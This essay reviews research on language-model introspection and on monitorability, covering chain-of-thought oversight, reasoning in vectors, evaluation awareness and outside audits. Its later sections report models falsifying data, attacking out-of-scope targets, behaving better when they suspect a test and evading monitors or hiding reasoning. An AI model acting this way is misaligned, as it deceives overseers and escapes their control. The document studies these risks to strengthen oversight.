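In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues used this kind of intervention on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, injecting 500 different concepts at layer 37. The model detected about 39% of the injections and raised no false alarms. Disabling whole attention layers made little difference. But when they replaced the output of the feed-forward part of layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection, detection fell to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. It was also the only component whose output from runs with an injection significantly raised detection when inserted into runs without one.

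To see what that layer computes, they used a readable stand-in for the feed-forward parts, like the one in Anthropic's study of addition. They ranked its features by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "no", and called the top 200 gates. A typical gate is most active when nothing has been injected. When they reset the gates in runs with an injection to their values from runs without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they did the reverse, the model claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of runs without an injection. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no comparable effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because the injection suppresses its default "no".

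The most important gate becomes less active when the researchers add a concept vector and also when they subtract it. A single feature can't compute this, since its activity rises in only one direction. Macar and colleagues found earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, that each respond to one kind of disturbance and suppress the gate. A simplified version has two carriers and a change of size x along one direction:

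carrier A = max(0, x)

carrier B = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 10 − carrier A − carrier B)

With no injection, x is 0, the gate is at 10 and the model outputs "no". If x is 8 or −8, one of the carriers rises to 8 and the gate falls to 2. The real network has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some are specific, such as features for geological terms that respond to an injection of "granite", while others normally respond to interjections or informal transitions in text. Disabling all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity, but disabling any small group of them had little effect on detection.

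This also fits an experiment in which the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both injections triggered detection 23.3% of the time, which a simple push towards "yes" would not produce.

The circuit seems to develop after pretraining. Gemma's base version, which has only been pretrained, reported detecting something in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. Its main gate responded much more weakly, and no single layer stood out. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published several stages of its training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues repeated this stage, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm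 rate by 14.4 percentage points. The difference fell to 0.6 points when they shuffled the better and worse answers, and the false-alarm rate was higher when they used only the better answers. They don't know why the comparison matters. In Dhoot's study of hints, the same kind of training made an OLMo model less open about what influenced its answers, so this training doesn't improve self-reports in general.

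Models may also detect more than they report. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate for weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers then trained a bias vector, a fixed vector added to the activations on every prompt. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, without adding false alarms. Their analysis suggests that the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report what existing parts of the network have already detected. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the network did not detect the injection.

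Naming the injected concept relies on largely different parts of the network from detecting the injection. To test naming by itself, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim of detection and let the model name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, whereas naming improved towards the late layers, where the vector acts more directly on the output. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detecting an injection and identifying its concept are different abilities.

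### Deciding whether to report and where

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a task that needs no judge to interpret the replies. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text. The model must give the label of the altered position or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counts, so it can't draw on anything it has already written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

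| Model | Found the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied a lot between them. Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of clean trials when the labels were letters in order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order. The researchers had also screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. The figures show that the ability exists and can be studied, but they overstate how well it works for an arbitrary concept.

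Much of the self-report depends on two groups of attention heads. The researchers searched the middle layers of each model for the 32 heads that together most influenced whether it named any position, and called them gate heads. In Qwen, giving these heads their clean values during altered runs raised "none" answers from 38% to 82%, and giving them their altered values during clean runs raised answers naming a position from 11% to 42%. The other models showed the same pattern.

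The second group, the router heads, are only one or two heads in a single later layer. When an injection occurs, these heads attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to a different candidate, the models on average named that candidate more often than any other answer. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the forced candidate 36% of the time and the true one 28%.

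The researchers used a crossed intervention to test how the two groups work together. Starting from a clean run, they gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position, such as the second word, and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another, such as the seventh. The three models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. But Qwen still answered "none" in 76% of altered runs where the router heads had altered outputs and the gate heads had clean ones, so information about the position was usually not enough by itself.

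Macar and colleagues had found no critical attention head, but the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Macar's group tested heads one at a time on a yes-or-no question, while Zou and colleagues chose the gate heads as a group. Naming a position also requires the network to carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues did not study the feed-forward parts.

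The researchers also tested whether the models were responding only to the size of the injected vector. If so, the models would also have located random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. They almost never did, and they named a position about as often as they did with no injection, or less often. The models also did poorly when the researchers put the concept's word, or a random one, into the list without an injection, although a model that merely noticed out-of-place words should have done well.

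Neither control rules out a reaction to unusually strong input. The vectors were added within the first four layers, where the residual stream is still close to the input words, and were three to six times as large as the activations they altered. A greatly amplified ordinary word differs both from a random vector and from the same word at normal strength. The gate heads still respond selectively. For concepts that the models located well, the injected change was only slightly larger than for other concepts, but it matched the patterns the heads respond to considerably better.

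### Whether a choice and the report of it share a cause

Injected concepts are artificial, so it would be more useful to trace a report about something the model does anyway. Atkinson and colleagues did this with their pairs of adapters. In each pair, one adapter reported its learned preferences accurately and the other did not.

Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates each component's effect from gradients (how much the output would change with a small change in the component). In the accurate adapters, the components that mattered most for both choices and reports were at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. These models apparently stored the preference in layers that contributed little to their reports.

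The researchers then checked the estimates with an intervention. They ranked each adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in these adapters, as expected if the two tasks share weights.

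Every accurate adapter was built on a late training checkpoint and every inaccurate one on an early checkpoint, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the checkpoints. Some accurate adapters seemed to use different parts for choices and reports. These adapters might be what the researchers call correct confabulators, which give the right answer through an unrelated process, or the method might have missed a shared cause.

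### Finding what a network is ready to say

All three studies start from a particular report and look for its causes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked more broadly which of a network's internal states it can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here, the inputs are the residual stream at one layer and position, and the outputs are the residual stream at the end of the network, at that position and every later one. The researchers computed these tables for a thousand stretches of text and averaged them to get a single matrix J for each layer. If h is an activation vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the network's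 final vector into token scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

token scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. The logit lens, which *Latent Introspection* used, is the same calculation without J. It treats a middle layer as if it already used the final layer's format, so it works less well in earlier layers.

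Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects that depend on the context. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. In three contexts, raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 4, 2 and 3, while raising the second by 1 changes it by 6, −6 and 0. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens vector for "spider" is (3, 0). An activation of (2, 5) scores 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6. The second number strongly affects the score in some contexts, but it does not represent the word consistently, and the lens gives it no weight.

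Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a large enough combination of these vectors could describe any activation, but only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point. This part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in the activations. The J-space's contents are useful from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that range the lens mostly produces noise, and after it the lens mostly shows the next token.

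### Report, control and reasoning

The method selects states for their effect on output, so some connection to reports is expected. The researchers still tested whether the J-space has a special role. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, Claude said "rugby".

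The researchers then built ordinary concept vectors, without the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variation. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Injected thoughts gave a similar result.

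To test whether Claude could control the contents of its J-space, the researchers told it to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" over the copied words. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text. A concept was more present in the J-space when Claude was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, as in Lindsey's experiment with aquariums.

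The network also uses these words in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the network used the animal to compute the number, and that the effect didn't just come from a little of "8" already being in the "spider" vector.

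To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the test would not simply stop it from answering.

| Largely unaffected, even by the strongest removal | Badly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions that need an unstated intermediate step |
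| Judging sentiment or grammar | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Translation and summaries |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

On the tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems suffered much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The written reasoning apparently replaced some of the internal storage that the researchers had removed, which fits the finding that models have to write down computations they can't complete internally.

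The removal also changed how Claude described itself. When the researchers asked for its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but it used more mechanical language and mentioned feelings less often. But its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the effect was not specific to self-reports.

### Computation that the model cannot describe

Some of the most informative tests involved tasks that did not depend on the J-space. In one, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. To do so, the network used information about the language that the swap did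 not change and that Claude's report did not reflect.

Another test used text with lines of regular length. When Claude continued such a text, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where Claude broke lines.

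A report can therefore be accurate without describing the state that guided the behaviour. Claude's answer of 46 was correct, but it came from a representation that formed because someone asked, while the line breaks depended on a different representation. If a user asked why Claude had started a new line, it might truthfully say that the line was 46 characters long, but that explanation would not be based on the process that produced the break. Answers to questions about other routine processing may have the same problem.

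On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, so a model might be able to report such intermediate results. But these results don't show how the model calculated each one. For 36 + 59, nobody has shown that the two parallel routes enter the J-space in a form that Claude could report.

The 10% figure measures variation in activations, not the number of ideas or the amount of computation, so it doesn't mean that a model is unable to report 90% of what it does. Much of the rest is low-level information about syntax. The lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how the words fit together. If a readout contains "fake", researchers can't tell from it whether the model judges a document to be fake or intends to fake something, and that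 difference matters when they use readouts in audits.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Gurnee and colleagues modelled their tests on global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, including speech. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They point out that the J-space was built to capture reportability. The finding that the same representations also serve reasoning and control is more informative, because the method did not guarantee it.

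They also questioned the parallel because estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items, far fewer than 25 concepts. But many of the 25 may be facets of one idea, and later tests supported this. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. Human conscious access also involves a sudden, all-or-nothing transition, which the first draft had not demonstrated in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about the start of the J-space's useful range, the activations settled on one country or the other. If reports depend on those later layers, a model may name one interpretation without being able to report that its input was ambiguous.

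A test suggested by Dehaene and Naccache showed that the J-space does more than prepare words for output. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name the implied country, but when Claude had to name a different one, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often.

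The commentators ask for tests of whether the J-space represents confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge, which is their most important request for people who want to rely on self-reports. They suspect that Claude, like people, often gives a fictitious account of its own processes, and cite its explanation of addition, but say that the evidence for this in the J-space is still thin. Their commentary is not an independent check of the results, because Anthropic ran the new experiments and the commentators discussed drafts with Lindsey. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and readouts for open models, so others can now repeat the work.

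### Whether the network represents its states as states

None of these studies clearly demonstrates second-order computation, in which the network represents an internal state as a state rather than just using it. Macar's circuit does more than directly make "yes" more likely, because it combines evidence from many kinds of disturbance. But many of its gates are also active before or during negative answers to ordinary questions. They look like parts of a general mechanism for saying no, which an unusual state happens to switch off.

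Zou and colleagues argue that their gate heads are indirect evidence of second-order computation, because a separate process controls whether the model reports information about the position. The model does have this separate process, but so can a system with no representation of its own states. A burglar alarm, for example, can have one circuit that controls whether it sounds and another that shows which window is open. The study of shared causes concerns grounding, and a stored preference could produce both choices and reports without any second-order step.

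The J-space contains better candidates. While Claude held citrus fruits in mind, the lens showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused" as well as "orange", so the network seemed to represent the activity along with its content. The words for the activity could also reflect the instruction to concentrate on something. When Claude failed to keep a forbidden concept out of mind, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. But Claude failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself may have produced these words.

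In another experiment, they wrote the beginning of Claude's answer so that it chose an option Claude had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, much more than when the prewritten answer contained a factual error or a wrong choice for someone else. Claude usually went on to defend the option. This signal is the most interesting of the three because it depends on Claude's own preferences. But the lens finds words that a model is inclined to say, and Claude could be inclined to object without representing that it has an objection.

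Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space holds representations of other states or only a more accessible version of the same information. A sharper test would leave "orange" in place, replace "imagine" with "read", and ask Claude where the idea of an orange came from. If Claude said it had read the word, and other parts of the network also began to treat the orange as part of the text, that would be much better evidence that the network represents what kind of state it is in.

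## Why computation that people cannot read is treated as a safety risk

Anthropic's researchers could trace only part of what Claude computes, and Claude's own explanations did not reliably supply the rest. For a sum such as 36 + 59 this hardly matters, because anyone can check the answer. It matters more when an agent works for hours on a company's servers and nobody can check everything it does. The usual argument for treating unreadable computation as a risk has four steps:

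1. Developers can test a system in only a sample of the situations it will meet.
2. The system may behave differently in a situation they did not test.
3. That difference would lie in how its internal computation responds to the new situation.
4. If overseers can neither read the computation nor get an honest report of it, they may not notice the difference until it has done harm.

A system that generalises badly from its training would pose the same problem, even if it did not want to deceive anyone.

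### How well the steps hold up

The limits of testing are partly a matter of arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of that model by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deception in AI systems. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would probably have seen nothing wrong:

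chance of no falsification in 100 runs = 0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84

At the same rate, a million such tasks would produce about 1,700 falsifications. Even this estimate assumes that later tasks resemble the tested ones.

There is good evidence that AI systems behave differently in unfamiliar situations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. He considers this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of making AI systems safe.

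More worryingly, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model's reasoning about whether it was being tested therefore affected its behaviour, at least in those tests.

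Evaluation awareness does not explain all good behaviour. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra than by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model wrote about being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness might also make behaviour worse. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope and often considered that the environment might be fake. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

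The claim that the difference lies in the internal computation is close to true by definition, since a network's output depends on its weights, its input and the random choice of tokens. But the relevant computation may not happen during a test. If a model has a backdoor and the test doesn't include the trigger, the model's activations may contain nothing unusual. Overseers would have to read the activations while people are using the model, or find the backdoor in the weights.

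How easily people notice harm depends mainly on what the model does. If an agent deletes a database, someone will notice, although perhaps too late. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious to a monitor that sees only actions. When a model does poor safety research, it is much harder to tell whether it underperformed on purpose. Unreadable computation therefore poses the greatest risk when deliberate harm looks like an honest mistake, or when nobody can undo the harm after noticing it.

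### Where the unreadable computation takes place

Every transformer does some of its computation in vectors that people cannot read. An ordinary model can do only a limited amount this way, because the top layer's results can return to the lower layers only as tokens. A long chain of reasoning must therefore pass repeatedly through readable text.

A model's ability partly determines how much it can do between those readable points. A more capable model can solve harder problems in a single pass through its layers, even with the same design.

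Other designs remove the limit by letting a model reason in vectors instead of text. One method, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Another feeds the final vector back to the first layer without converting it into a token. Safety researchers sometimes call such reasoning "neuralese". It is attractive because a vector can carry far more information than a token. Fortune (2026) reports that recurrent depth can also reduce the computing power each prompt needs.

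Google DeepMind has proposed a way to compare designs called opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of consecutive computation that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Counted in layers, for simplicity, a model with 80 layers might have these depths:

ordinary transformer: 80

middle 40 layers run four times per token: 20 + (4 × 40) + 20 = 200

final vector fed back for 500 steps before any text: 500 × 80 = 40,000

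These figures are upper limits on the depth each design allows. They don't show how much of that depth the model learns to use, or whether it uses any of it for something harmful. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends the measure but calls it incomplete. For example, agents might share stored activations, which could let them communicate unseen while adding little depth. Memories stored as vectors would raise a similar problem, since people can't read them the way they can read a text file of an agent's notes.

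Text can also become hard for people to read, and Schulz (2025) distinguishes gradual drift away from ordinary language, hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and reasoning so unlike human thought that people cannot follow it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, its unseen reasoning is largely limited to what it can do without writing.

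### Readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI systems that reason in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave before the system acts. They warned that this opportunity could disappear, and asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the experts who endorsed the paper.

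In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025), one of the lead authors, gave two reasons for the optimism. He said that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and that models struggle to leave information out of it even when told to. He also listed four threats: drift away from legible English, training that directly rewards certain reasoning text, indirect effects of other training, and a move to reasoning in vectors.

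Both reasons for optimism depend on what models cannot do, so they weaken as models improve. Neither guarantees that the text is complete, as the experiments with hints showed. The position is still sensible, because developers who follow it preserve a useful source of evidence without relying on it alone.

Preserving readable reasoning may conflict with other safety methods. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, also describes such reasoning as fragile. But it notes that supervising a model's reasoning steps might improve safety, even though this training could make the text less informative. Future research might show that the gain in safety justifies the loss of information.

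### What the AI Security Institute has found

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assesses how monitorability might change. It draws on interviews with 25 experts and examines five sources of evidence: behaviour, written reasoning, activations and circuits, memory, and training for honesty. It identifies more than twenty ways these sources could deteriorate and concludes that current oversight will probably erode unless developers intervene.

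The experts disagreed about several of these points, including whether designs that reason in vectors will become dominant. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, was fairly positive about the current situation and said that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. His main concern was that the problem might be unusually easy today. Flaws that a model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor, were already much harder to catch.

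By December, AISI had measurements from its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

In the clearest example, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. It measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra could solve problems that would take such a student an estimated 40 minutes, while no model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond an estimated 6 minutes.

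Mathematics problems have short, definite answers, and a model that can solve them without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily plan a long deception that way. The result still weakens the assumption that difficult reasoning has to appear in text. AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it, and has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI and OpenAI both report that recent models are more successful than earlier ones at evading automated monitors when told to.

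### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. If so, some of the model's reasoning might happen in repeated passes through its layers instead of in text. Several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit Nightingale, calling the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

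OpenAI disputed the report, telling Axios that Astra was not thinking in a hidden layer. The model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but OpenAI had not intended this. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had worked together on the 2025 position paper.

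The two sides agreed that Astra is harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, monitors given only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. The difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given everything generally did worse.

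Astra also has much more control over its reasoning text than Sol does. It followed OpenAI's instructions about that text, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that directly rewarding or penalising the text in training did not cause this, and quite confident that architecture changes did not either.

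That statement about architecture covers only the model's control over its text, not whether the design helped Astra do more without writing. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes have this effect. OpenAI has not published the information about Astra's design that outsiders would need to determine whether it did too.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning text is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with conversations and tool use, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning. He thinks researchers may find ways to reverse some of this. But if he is right about the causes, avoiding recurrent designs would not be enough to keep models' reasoning readable.

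OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests showed the model was better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend. In the replayed coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. Fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that monitors detect less of its misbehavior. Many of the violations OpenAI describes are visible actions, such as deleting data without permission, so the improvement is probably real. The same count would be much weaker evidence about misconduct that only the model's reasoning could reveal.

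### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review from October shows how these weaknesses affect an overall judgment of safety. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Part of its case was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

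METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

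One of their reasons was that they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result from such methods is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

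An argument based on limited capability also soon becomes outdated, because each new model may be more capable. Schulz suggests replacing it with an argument based on readable reasoning. Developers would have to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that monitors would detect any dangerous capability that depends on written reasoning. AISI's mathematics results make the first claim harder to show, and Astra's control over its text makes the second harder.

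### The case against requiring readability

People rely on many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. They had good evidence from patients that it worked, and an explanation would have added little. Employers likewise trust staff whose brains they cannot inspect.

The comparison with medicines fails in one respect, because an AI system, unlike an aspirin tablet, may act differently when it is being tested. People may also behave better when someone is watching, and employers respond with audits, divided responsibilities and the threat of legal action. Employers also have long experience of how people behave, but Pachocki argues that we can't assume AI systems generalise as people do, since a very different process produced them. A track record is also less useful when companies replace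 their models every few months.

The threat of legal action may depend on some transparency, because courts often need evidence of what someone knew or intended. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that accountability should not be sacrificed for greater capability.

A more practical objection is that overseers can limit what a system can do. A bank doesn't need to know what a cashier is thinking if the cashier can't open the vault. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, isolate it from the internet and require approval for irreversible actions. Clear instructions also help. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

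For many current uses, such limits probably do more for safety than reading activations would, but they are weakest with the systems that cause the most concern. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and two violations in 500 runs would be too many if each could do serious damage. A company that wants an agent to run its servers has to give it the permissions to do so. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat monitoring of actions as necessary for oversight but not sufficient.

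Better behavioural tests could also reduce the need to read a model's computation, but their results are hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Without the reasoning text, Apollo would not have known how much to discount those rates.

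A model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its own Mythos Preview model, which found signs of unstated awareness in 6.5% of cases and stated awareness in 0.8%. The 6.5% figure is only as reliable as the tools used to read the model's activations.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that reading a network may never provide high assurance. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI, though he still values it as one safeguard among several. AISI's interviews support his caution. Companies are starting to use linear probes in some products, but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough to offset losses elsewhere.

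An imperfect reading can still help if it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. Suppose a monitor of actions and a probe each miss 20% of serious misconduct. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same cases, the probe adds nothing and they still miss 20%. Without research into which methods tend to fail together, which Taylor recommends, nobody can be sure how much protection a combination provides.

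The objections show that unreadable computation is not dangerous in itself, and that tests and restrictions are enough for many systems. The argument for treating it as a risk is strongest when a system can cause serious harm, has wide permissions and may recognise when someone is testing it. Such a system might behave well in tests but harmfully in use, and only examining its internal computation, or getting an honest report of it, could rule that out.

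### How much transparency people ask for

Proposals range from better documentation to direct access to a model's internals.

| Request | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Independently checked information about how much a design can compute out of sight | Redwood Research |
| Regular measurement and reporting of the properties that oversight depends on | AISI |
| Designs and training that keep reasoning readable | *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, AISI |
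| Raw reasoning text, activations and versions with fewer safeguards, for outside evaluators | Apollo Research |
| Mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors or public bodies could enforce | Pachocki |

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside organisation could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the design. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and let outside experts run their own tests. These measures could have settled much of the argument over Astra, though they would not make any model more readable.

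In a proposal written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators be able to edit a model's reasoning, fine-tune the model and examine its activations. Apollo also says that if a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists reasoning text and, where appropriate, activations as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access unless the company can show that they don't need it. They could work in isolated environments to protect trade secrets.

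Some companies have begun to give outsiders access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

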